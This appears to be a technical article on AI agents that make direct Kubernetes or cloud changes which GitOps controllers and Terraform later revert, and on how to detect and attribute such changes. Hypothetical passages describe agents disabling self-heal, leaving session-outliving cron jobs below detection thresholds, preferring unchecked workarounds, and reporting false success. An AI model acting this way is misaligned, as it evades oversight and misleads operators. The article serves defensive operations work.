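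- **Field managers.** If the agent adds `--show-managed-fields` to that command, it can see before the patch that `kustomize-controller` owns the memory limit. If the `kubectl-patch` entry has gone when it looks again later, another client has probably overwritten the patch.
- **Sync status.** Argo CD stores this in its Application object, along with the self-heal setting. With read access to that object, an agent can get both through kubectl.
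- **Controller events.** `kubectl describe kustomization` shows what Flux applied. In Flux's example, the last event also includes "next run in 10m0s", so an agent could work out when to check again instead of waiting for a full interval.

An agent might mistake Argo CD's status for confirmation that its fix is still in place. iximiuz Labs' *Lesson in Kubelings*, a Kubernetes course, explains that Argo CD reports sync and health separately. "Synced" means that the live objects match Git, and "Healthy" means that the workload is running properly. Just after the reversal, "api" can be Synced because the fix is gone and it matches the 512Mi in Git again, and Healthy because the new containers have not yet run out of memory.

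### Tool servers for agents

Argo CD and Flux both have Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers that give agents this information. MCP is a standard for connecting AI assistants to outside tools. The two servers give very different amounts of warning.

The Flux MCP server can warn the agent before the change. Flux Operator's *Flux MCP Server Tools* says that an agent must set an `overwrite` option to patch an object that Flux manages, and that Flux will revert changes to any field in its manifest at the next reconciliation. So an agent that tries to patch "api" through this server learns that Flux manages it, but can then set the option and patch it anyway.

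Flux Operator's *AI Chat Guidelines for Flux MCP Server* tells assistants to avoid changing such objects unless the user explicitly asks, and to fix the source if the change should last. It also describes a tool that traces an object back to the Flux objects that manage it and their source. According to Flux Operator's *Flux MCP Server Prompting Guide*, the server sends only brief instructions, under 500 tokens, when an assistant connects. Whether an agent sees the longer guidance therefore depends on how someone has set up the agent.

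Two other tools on the Flux server could show the agent what will happen to its patch. The diff tool does a dry run under the Flux controller's name, without changing anything in the cluster. If the agent gives it the manifest from Git, the result should show the limit going from 2Gi to 512Mi. The reconciliation tool makes Flux run immediately, which cuts the wait from up to ten minutes to seconds. If Git still has the old limit, this brings the fault back, so it makes sense only after someone has committed the fix.

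For a Deployment, the events tool returns events for the Deployment, its ReplicaSets and its ten newest Pods. It leaves out the event for Flux's correction, which is recorded on the Kustomization, so the agent has to request the Kustomization's events separately.

The Argo CD server is less likely to warn the agent. Glama's directory entry for the server, *argocd-mcp*, lists 14 tools. One returns an Application, which contains the sync status, and others return events and managed resources. None is a general tool for patching Kubernetes objects, so the agent would probably raise the memory limit through kubectl, which doesn't require it to confirm an overwrite. To see the sync status, it would then have to think of querying the Argo CD server and know which application "api" belongs to.

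The tool descriptions don't help much with that. Most are a single sentence, such as "get_application_events returns events for application by application name", and none mentions drift or self-heal. Glama also lists no general instructions from the server, though it says it may have inspected the server before it started recording such instructions.

Both servers have a read-only mode, so a team can let an agent see the sync status without giving it a new way to change the cluster.

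## Repeated conflict between an agent and a controller

When the restarts return after the controller reverts the agent's patch, a new alert may bring the agent back to "api". If it reaches the same diagnosis and sends the same patch, the controller will revert it again, and the cycle can continue indefinitely. The controller conflicts described below occurred between ordinary programs, so this account of how an agent would behave in one is mostly inference.

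### Fights between ordinary controllers

In the usual example, Git declares two replicas of a Deployment, and an autoscaler raises the count to five when load rises. At the next reconciliation, Flux scales the Deployment back to two to match Git. The load is still high, so the autoscaler scales it up again. This can go on forever, according to the Flux project. Both programs are working as configured, and neither has a rule for what to do when its changes are repeatedly undone.

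Flux's article on ignore rules reports a worse case on a small cluster, where Git declared far more replicas than the autoscaler's minimum.

1. Flux reconciled and raised the Deployment to the count in Git.
2. The extra Pods did not fit on the existing machines, so a second autoscaler, which adds and removes machines, started a new one.
3. The first autoscaler cut the Deployment back to its minimum.
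4. The new machine had nothing left to run, and the second autoscaler removed it.
5. At the next interval, Flux raised the count again.

This became a SEV2 incident, the second most serious level at many companies. The account is one person's experience and gives no cluster size, interval or duration, so we can't use it to estimate how often conflicts get this bad. But it shows that a conflict over one number can spread to a component that wasn't involved.

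Repeated conflicts can also occur over text fields. cert-manager, a program that manages certificates, fills in a field called `caBundle` on some objects. If the manifest in Git sets that field to an empty string, Flux empties it at every reconciliation and cert-manager fills it again.

Operators can resolve such conflicts by letting only one writer manage the field, for instance with an ignore rule. This works for an autoscaler or cert-manager because the operator knows in advance which field it will write, but an agent can write to any field its credentials allow.

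### Detecting a fight by its speed

According to Google Cloud, Config Sync logs the drift and reports error KNV2005 when an object it manages receives more than five updates a minute. The error appears in the status of the RootSync or RepoSync object, which tells Config Sync what to sync. The message includes the approximate update rate and a warning that Config Sync may be in conflict with another controller.

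Google Cloud recommends finding the disputed field by running `kubectl get` with `--watch -o yaml`, which prints a new copy of the object after each update, and comparing the copies. In a conflict over the memory limit of "api", the value would alternate between 2Gi and 512Mi.

A limit of five updates a minute suits two programs that respond within seconds, but an agent is slower. Suppose the agent takes two minutes to notice the restarts, diagnose them and patch the Deployment, and Config Sync then reverts the patch almost at once. "api" receives two updates every two minutes, one from the agent and one from Config Sync, which averages one a minute and stays below the limit.

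Counting both writers, a round that lasts L seconds produces 120/L updates a minute, which exceeds five only if L is below 24. Google Cloud does not specify whether both writers' updates count. If only Config Sync's corrections do, the round would have to be shorter than 12 seconds. Agents in the SREGym tests read far too much before their first repair to be that fast. An agent could be fast enough if it wrote a script to resend the patch every few seconds, and Config Sync should detect that fight as easily as one with another controller.

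A longer measuring period detects conflicts that repeat less often. Red Hat's feature request *Alert for constantly syncing GitOps applications* proposes an alert when Argo CD syncs more than five times in 30 minutes. It describes customers whose Argo CD and other tools change the same object every few minutes, which loads the Kubernetes API and may repeatedly redeploy resources. Red Hat's tracker lists the request as unresolved, but the request includes a query on an existing Argo CD metric, so a team could set up the alert itself.

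The alert would fire if there were a reversal every two minutes, which makes 15 syncs in half an hour, but not if there were one every ten minutes, which makes only three. Lowering the threshold would catch the slower conflict but also set off the alert when a busy team merges several commits. For agents, it would probably work better to track how the values change. If a memory limit goes from 512Mi to 2Gi and back three times in a day, that indicates a conflict, however slowly it happens.

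### How Argo CD slows a fight down

Argo CD uses exponential backoff, waiting longer before each successive self-heal. The *argocd-application-controller Command Reference* gives a first wait of 2 seconds, a factor of 3 and a cap of 300 seconds, so the waits are 2, 6, 18, 54 and 162 seconds, then 300 seconds each time.

Two details in the current Argo CD source code affect how this works against an agent. The first self-heal after a new commit has no wait. For later ones, Argo CD measures the wait from the end of its previous sync, not from the agent's patch, so a patch that arrives after the wait has run out gets no extra time. (The fixed self-heal timeout of 5 seconds applies in this code only when no backoff is configured.)

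The table shows how long the 2Gi limit would last, leaving out the time Argo CD needs to notice the change and sync.

| Self-heals since the last new commit | Wait after the previous sync | 2Gi lasts, if the agent patches 10 seconds after that sync | 2Gi lasts, if the agent patches 2 minutes after that sync |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0 seconds | 0 seconds |
| 1 | 2 seconds | 0 seconds | 0 seconds |
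| 2 | 6 seconds | 0 seconds | 0 seconds |
| 3 | 18 seconds | 8 seconds | 0 seconds |
| 4 | 54 seconds | 44 seconds | 0 seconds |
| 5 | 162 seconds | 152 seconds | 42 seconds |
| 6 or more | 300 seconds | 290 seconds | 180 seconds |

For the backoff to work, Argo CD has to count the rounds of a conflict, and at first it did not do this correctly. Every sync in such a conflict succeeds, so if the count returns to zero after each success, the wait never grows beyond its shortest length. The 2025 release notes for Argo CD 3.0.5 list a fix that added a cooldown to keep the backoff from resetting too early.

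Argo CD's *v3.2 to 3.3* upgrade notes mark the cooldown flag, `--self-heal-backoff-cooldown-seconds`, as deprecated, and the current command reference no longer lists it. The current code keeps the count of self-heal attempts from one successful self-heal to the next, and resets it to zero when it syncs a new commit that changes the application.

The backoff protects the cluster fairly well, because once the waits reach the cap, Argo CD self-heals an application at most 12 times an hour. That is six times in 30 minutes, which is right at the threshold of Red Hat's proposed alert, so a long conflict might stop triggering the alert.

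The growing waits can mislead the agent. An agent that patches two minutes after each sync would see its first five patches reversed immediately, the sixth last 42 seconds and the seventh last three minutes. If it checked the seventh patch after 2.5 minutes, the median for successful agents in Incident-Arena, it would find 2Gi in place. It could then conclude that repeating the patch had worked and report success 30 seconds before the reversal.

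The backoff also covers the whole application. While Argo CD waits to correct the memory limit, it skips self-healing for every other object in that application. If someone deletes a declared object during the conflict, it could stay missing for up to five minutes.

### What each round costs

Each round of the fight over "api" changes the memory limit twice and so causes two rollouts.

Suppose Flux reconciles every ten minutes. The agent patches "api" at 03:04, Flux reverts the patch at 03:10, and the out-of-memory kills return at 03:14. A new alert leads the agent to patch "api" again at 03:16. Flux reverts that patch at 03:20, the kills return at 03:24, and the agent patches again at 03:26. Each ten-minute round includes two rollouts, one for the patch and one for the revert. That makes 12 rollouts an hour and, with three replicas, 36 new Pods.

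The memory that Kubernetes reserves for "api" also swings between 1.5Gi and 6Gi. If 6Gi does not fit on the existing machines, an autoscaler may add a machine after each patch and remove it after the controller reverts the patch. That would be much like the Flux author's incident, except that the conflict would be over a memory limit instead of a replica count.

While the agent keeps raising the limit in this example, containers run out of memory for about two minutes in every ten. If it stopped at 03:14, they would keep restarting until someone changed the limit in Git. The repeated changes waste resources and add six "fixed" incidents an hour to the incident log, but the people using "api" may be better off than if the agent stopped. With Argo CD, they would probably gain nothing from the first few changes, because Argo CD can revert the limit before a single 2Gi Pod is ready.

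### How an agent differs from a controller

An autoscaler that conflicts with the controller writes the same field every time, but an agent whose patch seems to have failed may try different changes, such as a 4Gi memory limit and then more replicas. The controller reverts changes to fields declared in Git, but it will probably leave anything Git doesn't declare, such as a second Deployment the agent creates to share the load.

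Trial and error against a controller therefore favours changes that the controller doesn't check. This can happen even if the agent isn't trying to evade the controller. The agent keeps trying until the symptom disappears, and the changes that last long enough to make it disappear tend to be the ones outside Git. The team then has an unrecorded workaround on top of the original fault.

There is some evidence that agents will settle for a fix that only removes the symptom. *The Long Game* (Li, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) describes the Self-Defining Operator, a group of agents that deploys and repairs applications on Kubernetes. It occasionally resolved a failure by breaking an unstated rule, for example by relaxing a resource limit when the real problem was a memory leak. The paper doesn't report how often this happened or mention a GitOps controller.

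That example could also apply to "api". If the service leaks memory, a 2Gi limit only postpones the kills, and restoring 512Mi may be correct. The repeated conflict doesn't show which value is better.

#### Changing the controller's settings

An agent that works out why its patches disappear may suspend reconciliation in Flux or turn off self-heal in Argo CD. According to Red Hat Scholars' tutorial *Argo CD Self-Healing Capabilities*, anyone with the necessary permissions can switch self-heal on or off at any time. In the dashboard, this takes a button click and a confirmation. An agent with write access to the Application object could do it with one kubectl command.

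Ordinary troubleshooting advice could lead an agent to disable the GitOps controller. Google Cloud's remedies for a controller fight include disabling or uninstalling the other controller, meaning the one in conflict with Config Sync. An agent whose patches keep disappearing could take "the other controller" to mean Config Sync itself. Concern about this risk is based on what permissions allow, not on a recorded incident.

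Turning off self-heal would affect every object in the application, not just the memory limit. It also might not preserve the 2Gi limit. According to the Argo CD documentation, if an application has several sources, a change in one of them can trigger a sync even with self-heal off. Some teams also keep the Application object itself in Git and have another Application manage it. If the managing Application has self-heal on, it should turn the setting back on, which would create a second conflict, over the controller's configuration.

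An agent could also create a scheduled job that resends its patch every minute. Because the job was never declared in Git, the GitOps controller would not change or delete it, and the job would keep resending the patch after the agent's session ended. With one patch and one reversal a minute, "api" would receive two updates a minute, still below the threshold for KNV2005.

#### Starting again in each session

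According to Li and colleagues, today's agents start each session from scratch, so if a failure recurs, a new agent has to find the cause again. An agent can therefore easily bypass a limit on attempts by accident. If its instructions allow three attempts per session and every alert opens a new session, it can patch "api" every ten minutes all night because each patch counts as a first attempt.

The Self-Defining Operator addresses this with a knowledge base of files in which its agents record each incident, its cause and the fix. On the SREGym benchmark, records from an earlier run reduced the mean time to resolve a failure by 38%. The test favoured memory because the earlier run had covered the same benchmark.

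With a GitOps controller in the cluster, such a memory could make the conflict worse. In this system, an agent separate from the repair agent decides whether the application is healthy, then writes the record. If it does so at 03:05, the record will give 2Gi as the fix for "api", and the next agent will apply the same patch sooner. Li and colleagues list outdated records as an open problem, though their example is a change to the application's code. To break the loop, a person or a program has to add to the record that the limit returned to 512Mi at 03:10.

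### Stopping rules

Most of these loops would end if agents checked whether their change had been reversed before retrying, limited the number of attempts, and handed over to a person. These rules follow from how the controllers work, but the numbers suggested here are based on judgement rather than test results.

#### Check for a reversal before retrying

Before trying again, the agent should reread the field it changed. If the limit is still 2Gi and the failing Pods have it too, the diagnosis was wrong or incomplete, and a different repair is reasonable. If the limit is 512Mi again, another writer has reversed the patch, and the agent should identify that writer before changing anything. Any other value suggests that someone else is working on the same problem.

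This check is more reliable than one made just after the patch, which may be too early to catch a reversal. If a reversal brought the fault back, it has already happened and the agent will see it.

The agent needs to know what it changed, even if it made the change in an earlier session. An incident ticket is a better place to record this than an annotation on "api", because Flux's default policy removes annotations added with kubectl.

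Without a record, the Deployment's revision number can still indicate a repeated conflict. Kubernetes increases this number with each rollout, even one that restores an earlier Pod template. If it has risen by 12 in an hour and nobody has committed anything, the agent and the controller are probably overwriting each other's changes. Google Cloud suggests watching `metadata.generation`, another counter, but that one also rises when an autoscaler changes the replica count.

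#### Limit the number of attempts

After a confirmed reversal, the agent should send the same patch at most once more. A repeat can make sense if the reversal was a one-off. With self-heal off, for instance, Argo CD may have restored 512Mi only because someone made a commit, and a second patch would last until the next commit. If the controller reverts changes routinely, a repeat is pointless. Waiting longer between attempts would reduce the number of rollouts but wouldn't end the conflict.

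A limit on repeated attempts must apply across sessions and cover all attempts to fix the same symptom, including those that use different patches. Otherwise, an agent that raises memory to 2Gi, then 3Gi, then 4Gi would have each change counted as a first attempt.

The limit should not apply in the same way to repairs that stayed in place but didn't work. Agents in SREGym sometimes recovered from a wrong diagnosis, and a limit of two attempts of any kind would have prevented some of those recoveries.

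#### Hand over to a person

Once the agent reaches the limit, it should stop changing the cluster and contact someone who can change Git or the controller. It should also ask before suspending reconciliation or turning off self-heal. An instruction to ask first is weaker than credentials that don't allow the change, but it still applies when the agent has more access than it needs.

The message should include the field, both values, the times of each patch and reversal, and the field manager that now owns the limit. It should also report what happened to the service at each value, because the repeated changes amount to a crude experiment. If the containers ran out of memory every time the limit was 512Mi and never when it was 2Gi, that is decent evidence for raising the limit in Git, although a slow leak could produce the same pattern over such short periods.

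Because "api" is still failing, the agent should page the engineer on call rather than just leave a ticket. The engineer might reasonably let the agent keep patching until someone approves a commit, accepting 12 rollouts an hour so that the service works most of the time.

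## What happens when a direct change is not reverted

If the controller does not revert the agent's 2Gi limit, the restarts stop, the alerts clear, and nobody has an urgent reason to compare the cluster with Git. Problems start later, when something applies the old value or someone relies on the file in Git.

### Settings that leave a change in place

Several common settings have this effect, and some of them are defaults.

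| Setting | What reveals the change | What would undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Argo CD, manual sync | OutOfSync status | A person starting a sync |
| Argo CD, automated sync without self-heal | OutOfSync status | The next new commit |
| Flux Helm release, drift detection in "warn" mode | A Kubernetes event | The next Helm upgrade |
| Flux Helm release, drift detection disabled | Nothing | The next Helm upgrade |
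| Terraform, for a change to a cloud resource | Nothing until someone runs a plan | The next apply |

An operator who turns on Argo CD's automated sync and changes nothing else gets the behaviour in the second row. The case in the first row can be harder to recognise because, according to Argo CD, setting `enabled: false` in the automated sync policy stops automated syncs even if the same policy has `selfHeal: true`. An agent that reads only the `selfHeal` line could wrongly expect Argo CD to revert its change.

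The OutOfSync status is a weak warning because it doesn't show how many differences there are. Once a direct change to the memory limit has made the application OutOfSync, a second direct change doesn't alter the status.

In "warn" mode, Flux writes the detailed differences to the controller's log only at debug level, so people may see only the short event. The next chart upgrade should restore 512Mi, even though `kubectl-patch` owns the field, because Helm upgrades that use server-side apply always force conflicts.

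### A fix that disappears days later

Suppose Argo CD manages "api" with automated sync on and self-heal off. On Monday at 03:04, the agent raises the memory limit to 2Gi and the restarts stop. Argo CD marks the application OutOfSync but does not revert the change, because it has already synced the current commit.

On Thursday at 14:00, a developer changes the log level of "api" from "info" to "debug", and a colleague approves the one-line edit. Argo CD has not synced this commit before, so it applies the files, including the 512Mi limit. A few minutes later the containers start running out of memory.

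The log level change now wrongly looks like the cause of the crashes, because they began just after the deployment, the commit changed nothing else, and debug logging can plausibly use more memory. Reverting the commit, the obvious response, doesn't stop the crashes. The revert is a new commit, so Argo CD syncs again, restoring the old log level but keeping the memory limit at 512Mi. Argo CD's rollback command is unavailable while automated sync is on, and it wouldn't help anyway, because every earlier version in Git also has the 512Mi limit.

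If the team had instead started with `kubectl rollout undo`, Kubernetes would have restored Monday's Pod template, which it keeps from the earlier rollout, with both the 2Gi limit and the old log level. The service would have recovered because of the limit, but the recovery would have seemed to prove that the log level caused the crashes. The limit would also have been a direct change again, so the next commit would have removed it.

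If an application has several sources, such as a Helm chart from one repository and its settings from another, a change to any of them can trigger a sync, even without a commit to the files for "api". If another team updates the chart on Thursday, the repository that holds the memory limit will have no new commit to investigate. Changing the application's parameters can also trigger a sync, without a commit to any repository.

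How long the fix lasts depends on how often the application changes. With ten commits a day, the limit would be back at 512Mi within hours, while people still remember the incident. An application that changes twice a year could keep the fix for months, and the people on duty when the limit reverts may never have heard of the fix.

Arthur, in *Git as source of truth is a property, not a slogan*, retells a case in which someone used `kubectl edit` on a ConfigMap to fix a database connection problem but did not update the Helm chart. Six months later, a routine deployment restored the old database address, and new Pods could not connect. Rolling back to the previous image also failed, because both images read the same configuration. The team had used Helm's `--atomic` option, which undoes a failed upgrade, but it did not help because the upgrade succeeded and the errors came afterwards. The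 article leaves out the company and the dates, so the case is only an illustration.

A late reversal can leave a service worse off than it was before the fix, because other parts of the system may have adapted to it. IBM's *What is configuration drift?* gives the hypothetical example of a server that receives a larger connection pool as a hotfix. The load balancer then sends it more traffic. When a new deployment replaces the server, the replacement lacks the hotfix and crashes under the extra load. Something similar could happen to "api" if the team removed a replica on Tuesday because the larger Pods were handling the load well.

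### Decisions based on the wrong file

Any environment that a team builds from Git gets the 512Mi limit, including a copy in a second region or a replacement for a lost cluster. In a replacement cluster, "api" would start crashing in the middle of the recovery. A staging environment might not expose the problem beforehand, since test traffic may never push memory use past 512Mi.

KubeDojo's *Drift Detection and Remediation*, a course module, tells a story very close to the running example. An engineer raised a live memory limit to 2Gi after out-of-memory kills and forgot to update the 512Mi limit in Git. Argo CD was on manual sync, so production kept the fix for three months, while a staging environment built from Git did not have it. By then 47 resources were out of sync and nobody knew which configuration was right. The module gives no source for the story, and the story is inconsistent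 about whether the errors appeared in staging or production.

A pull request shows reviewers how two versions of the files differ, but not how either differs from the live cluster. The colleague who approved the new log level on Thursday therefore also approved cutting the live memory limit by three quarters, though the cut didn't appear in the diff. Anyone who plans capacity from the files would also underestimate the memory that the cluster reserves for "api".

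A later agent could make the same mistake. Suppose someone asks it to reduce costs. It reads 512Mi in the repository, finds no restarts since Monday in the monitoring data, and concludes that "api" runs comfortably within 512Mi. It might then propose 384Mi. No study appears to have tested this, but an agent that doesn't check the live object can't notice the mistake.

An agent that checks the live object can still go wrong if it assumes that the file is right. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) describes a pair of agents that verify live infrastructure against its declared specification. One picks properties from the specification and the other writes tool calls to check them. The system needs results from at least two different tools before it reaches a conclusion, which protects it against a tool that returns wrong data. When one tool was faulty, the system averaged 50% accuracy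 on AIOpsLab, a benchmark of faults in cloud applications, compared with 27.3% for a standard single agent.

For "api", though, both tools would correctly report 2Gi, and the system would conclude with more confidence that the Deployment violates its specification. The cross-checking tests the tools but assumes the specification is right. A report of the mismatch would still be useful, but an agent that changed the Deployment to match the specification would bring the crashes back.

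The missing commit also makes it harder to undo a bad change. If the 2Gi limit turns out to hide a memory leak, the team has no commit to revert. It can run a manual sync to restore what Git declares, but a full sync also overwrites other direct changes to declared fields in the application, including good ones. With 47 resources out of sync, the team would have to examine each one before syncing.

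### How Terraform undoes a change

Suppose the agent also enlarges the cloud database behind "api" from a medium instance to a large one, using the provider's command-line tool. Terraform uses a state file to compare the configuration in Git with the real database. *Purpose of Terraform State*, by Terraform's developer HashiCorp, explains that this file links each declared resource to the ID of a real object, records dependencies between resources, and caches their attributes.

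According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, Terraform makes a plan in three steps.

1. It reads the existing remote objects and updates its copy of the state to match them. This is the refresh.
2. It compares the configuration with the refreshed state.
3. It proposes actions that would make the real objects match the configuration.

The database's size would change as follows:

| Moment | Configuration in Git | Terraform state | Real database |
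|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent's change | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| After the agent's change | Medium | Medium | Large |
| During the next plan | Medium | Large, in memory only | Large |
| After a normal apply | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| After a refresh-only apply instead | Medium | Large | Large |

An engineer who runs `terraform apply` for an unrelated reason therefore also sees a plan to shrink the database. By default, Terraform shows the plan and asks for approval, which is more warning than Argo CD gives before an automated sync. The warning helps only if the engineer reads the whole plan and knows that the large size was deliberate. If a pipeline applies plans without review, nobody has a chance to stop the change.

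Reversing a direct change can do more damage than a resize, because Terraform has to destroy a resource and create a new one when the provider cannot change an attribute in place. HashiCorp's *Manage resource drift* warns that manual changes can lead Terraform to destroy or recreate resources unintentionally.

The last row of the table covers refresh-only mode, which updates Terraform's recorded state without changing the infrastructure. HashiCorp suggests it for cases such as a deliberate change during an incident. It can give false reassurance, because the size is still "medium" in the configuration and the next normal plan will still propose shrinking the database. It may also remove evidence of the direct change. Before the refresh-only apply, Terraform can report that the database changed outside Terraform. Afterwards, the recorded state matches the real database, so the proposed reduction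 looks like the result of an ordinary edit to the configuration.

#### Plans that miss the change

The refresh can be slow, because Terraform queries every resource in its state. HashiCorp says larger users often use `-refresh=false`, which skips the queries, and `-target`, which limits the plan to chosen resources. With `-refresh=false`, Terraform would compare "medium" in the configuration with "medium" in its cached state, find no difference and leave the database large. The reversal could then come much later, when someone runs a full plan.

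A team can also use the `ignore_changes` setting to make Terraform disregard an attribute. The database would then stay large, although HashiCorp notes that Terraform can still report the outside change.

HCP Terraform, HashiCorp's hosted service, can check for drift between runs, but an engineer can stop these checks by accident. According to HashiCorp, the service pauses them if the latest run failed or if someone cancelled or discarded it, and resumes them after a successful apply. If an engineer discards the plan to shrink the database and goes to ask who made the change, the service stops checking that workspace for drift until an apply succeeds.

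### Resources that Terraform did not create

Terraform refreshes only the resources in its state, so a plan does not list a resource that an agent created with another tool. HashiCorp's drift tutorial shows how little a plan can reveal about such a resource. The reader first uses Terraform to create a server with a security group (a set of firewall rules) that allows SSH connections. The reader then uses Amazon's command-line tool to create a second group that opens port 8080 and to replace the server's first group with it.

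The refresh-only plan reports the swap because the server is in the state and its list of security groups has changed. The new group appears only as an ID, so the plan doesn't show its rule, which accepts traffic from any address. A normal apply would try to reattach the SSH group and detach the new one, but the new group would remain in the account with nothing in Terraform referring to it. If the agent had created a separate server instead, the plan would not show it.

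HashiCorp's *Continuous validation* confirms that the hosted drift checks have the same gap. They do not detect user accounts created outside Terraform or changes to attributes that Terraform does not manage. An agent that creates an account to handle an incident could therefore leave working credentials behind while every later plan shows no changes.

Terraform 1.14, which Scalr dates to November 2025, added a way to search for unmanaged resources. HashiCorp's *Import existing resources in bulk* describes query files in which an engineer names a resource type to look for. The search is separate from the plan, so somebody has to think to run it and know which resource type to name. The example in HashiCorp's *terraform search and import find resources and bring them into terraform* searches one region for running servers whose `ManagedBy` tag is "unmanaged", so it would miss a server that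 an agent created without that tag.

### What a missing commit leaves out

A commit stores the old and new values with an author, a time and a message. If the change went through a pull request, the team also has the reviewer's approval and any discussion. The agent's patch creates none of this. Losing the reason for the change is probably the most serious, because the team can read the current value from the cluster at any time but can't tell from it whether 2Gi was a measured requirement or a hurried guess.

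Reddit's outage of 14 March 2023 shows the harm an unreverted direct change can do, although it did not involve an AI agent or a controller reverting a fix. iximiuz Labs' *Incident file* says that an upgrade of Reddit's oldest Kubernetes cluster removed a label that the networking configuration used to select machines, and the cluster's Pod network collapsed. Reddit's account, quoted in Geek Cookbook's *How a Kubernetes 1.24 upgrade broke Reddit for > 5h* (2023), says that this configuration was "committed nowhere" and left engineers nothing to follow. One engineer happened to remember the feature and worked out its role during the postmortem.

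A commit would have given engineers something to search before the upgrade and during the outage, though it would not have kept the label in place. When an agent makes the change, there may be nobody who remembers it, because the agent's session has ended.

IBM points out that an organisation can also fail an audit if its documented security settings differ from those in the live environment.

Some traces of the patch remain. The `kubectl-patch` entry in the Deployment's ownership record is little help in the Thursday example, because Argo CD's sync would remove it just before anyone started looking. The old Pod template lasts longer, since Kubernetes keeps ten earlier versions by default. An engineer who compares them with `kubectl rollout history` can see that the limit went from 512Mi to 2Gi and back.

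The agent's transcript or the incident ticket may contain the reason for the change, if the team keeps them and someone knows which one to open. If the team has turned on the API server's audit log, it can identify the account that sent the patch, but it won't record the reason.

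## Using drift detection to find agents' unrecorded changes

A drift report will show the agent's 2Gi limit if it is still live the next morning. The report won't show who made the change, why, or whether anyone approved it, so a team looking for agents' unrecorded changes has to combine drift detection with other records. An agent appears in those records like any other client, so most of what follows comes from product documentation rather than tests with agents.

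### From a difference to an explanation

Suppose Argo CD manages "api" with self-heal off. The agent patches the Deployment at 03:04 on Monday, and an engineer looks into the OutOfSync status at 09:00. The engineer has four things to do.

1. Find the difference. The live memory limit is 2Gi, and the limit in Git is 512Mi.
2. Match it against commits and approved exceptions. If someone merged a change from 2Gi to 512Mi a minute ago, the controller is just behind. An ignore rule, an open pull request or an incident ticket could also explain the difference. Here the engineer finds none of these.
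3. Attribute it to an identity. The ownership record shows that `kubectl patch` set the limit at 03:04, and the API server's audit log shows which account sent the request.
4. Investigate. The engineer reads the agent's transcript, checks how much memory "api" really uses, and decides whether 2Gi belongs in Git.

A program can do the first two steps for every difference in the cluster, and most of the third. The fourth usually needs a person, so it helps to discard ordinary differences before then.

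DevToCash's tutorial *Build a 'What Changed?' Agent* (2026) shows how to automate a similar search during incidents. Its read-only agent collects changes from six sources, including Kubernetes rollouts, Argo CD syncs, Terraform applies and AWS calls. It puts them on one timeline and ranks them by how close they came to the start of the alert and how much of the failing service they affect. If a source doesn't identify who made a change, the agent records the actor as "unknown". The tutorial reports no test results.

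### What each record shows

#### Field managers

The ownership record is the easiest to get, because it is part of the Deployment itself. It identifies the program that made a change but not who ran it.

The timestamps in `managedFields` can make a change look more recent than it is. According to Kubernetes' *ManagedFieldsEntry*, each entry has one timestamp, which changes whenever the manager adds a field, removes one or changes a value. If an engineer uses `kubectl patch` on another field of "api" on Wednesday at 11:00, both changes should end up in one entry with Wednesday's time, so the agent's change would seem to date from Wednesday.

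The manager's name isn't firm evidence either, because the client can choose it.

#### The Kubernetes audit log

The audit log records requests to the API server and the accounts that sent them. According to Kubernetes' *Auditing*, the API server logs nothing unless an operator supplies a policy file, whose rules set a level of detail for each kind of request. At the Metadata level, the log would show that an account patched "api" at 03:04 but not what it changed. The Request level adds the request body, and RequestResponse also adds the object the server returned.

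At the Request level, a shortened entry for the agent's patch might look like this:

```json
{
  "level": "Request",
  "verb": "patch",
  "user": {"username": "system:serviceaccount:ops:incident-agent"},
  "objectRef": {"resource": "deployments", "name": "api"},
  "requestObject": {"spec": {"template": {"spec": {"containers": [
    {"name": "api", "resources": {"limits": {"memory": "2Gi"}}}]}}}},
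  "requestReceivedTimestamp": "2026-10-05T03:04:00.000000Z"
}
```

The entry has the new value but not the old one, which the engineer has to get from Git or from an earlier version of the Deployment.

Some fields in an audit log entry are more reliable than others. The API server authenticates the user, but the client reports its own user agent, which Kubernetes' *kube-apiserver Audit Configuration (v1)* warns "must not be trusted". The client can also set every source address in the entry except the last.

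Some entries hold more detail about a service account, the kind of account that programs use. Elastic, which sells monitoring software, points out that an entry identifies only the account unless it includes the name of the Pod that made the call. Kubernetes' *KEP-4193*, a design document, describes how an administrator can use the token ID from a suspicious request to find the earlier request that issued the token. If every agent session gets its own token, this should let the administrator trace a patch to the session that made it.

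The log can have gaps because operators keep its files for a limited number of days, and because a cluster that sends its log to an outside service drops events if its buffer overflows. Kubernetes counts failed exports in a metric, `apiserver_audit_error_total`, so a team can at least tell that entries are missing.

#### Cloud logs

The Kubernetes log doesn't cover changes that an agent makes through a cloud provider's API, such as enlarging the database behind "api". AWS records these calls in its CloudTrail service.

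Programs on AWS often work under a role, a set of permissions they take on temporarily. AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element* shows that the log entry for an action taken under a role contains both the role and a session name. An administrator can also require a source identity, which identifies whoever first took on a role and stays in the log even if that session later switches to another role. But if an agent starts from a developer's login, the source identity will probably be the developer's.

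AWS also runs MCP servers through which agents can call its services. When an agent uses one, AWS puts the server's name in three fields of the log entry for the resulting call. AWS classes these calls as data events, which a team's log includes only if the team turns them on. For its general-purpose MCP server, AWS also logs a session ID and a copy of each tool call's parameters. An engineer could use the session ID to find everything the agent did in the session when it enlarged the database.

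### Why an agent needs its own identity

This attribution fails if the agent shares an account with someone else. Iddio's *Kubernetes Audit Logging Is Not Enough* gives the example of a developer, Alice, whose coding agent uses her credentials. The API server logs `alice@example.com` whether she typed the command or the agent sent it. Iddio sells a proxy that addresses this problem, but its description of the log is right. An entry from 03:04, when Alice was asleep, probably came from the agent, but one from 14:00 could have come from either of them.

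This is probably common. AWS warns that developers often let agents use their own administrator credentials, shared development roles or even production roles. A shared tool server that uses one credential for everyone who connects has a similar effect, because only the server appears in the log.

The fix is to give each agent its own service account in the cluster and its own role in the cloud. One account for all agents would distinguish agents' changes from people's, but it wouldn't show which agent raised the limit. On AWS, the team can also put the incident number in the session name, so that anyone reading the log entry can find the ticket.

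AWS introduced markers for calls through its MCP servers so that customers could treat those calls differently from a developer's direct calls. The markers don't replace a separate role for the agent, because they cover only calls through those servers. If the agent uses AWS's ordinary command-line tool, the log entry shows the role but no marker. A team that runs its own MCP server can tag the agent's sessions instead, but the tags are reliable only if the server sets them correctly.

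Kubernetes also supports impersonation, in which one account acts as another. Kubernetes' *User Impersonation* describes the permissions required, and the audit log has separate fields for the real and the impersonated user. If Alice's agent logged in as Alice but impersonated an account called "incident-agent", the log entry would show both. This distinguishes the agent's changes from Alice's only if the agent is set up to always use impersonation, since Alice's credentials also work without it.

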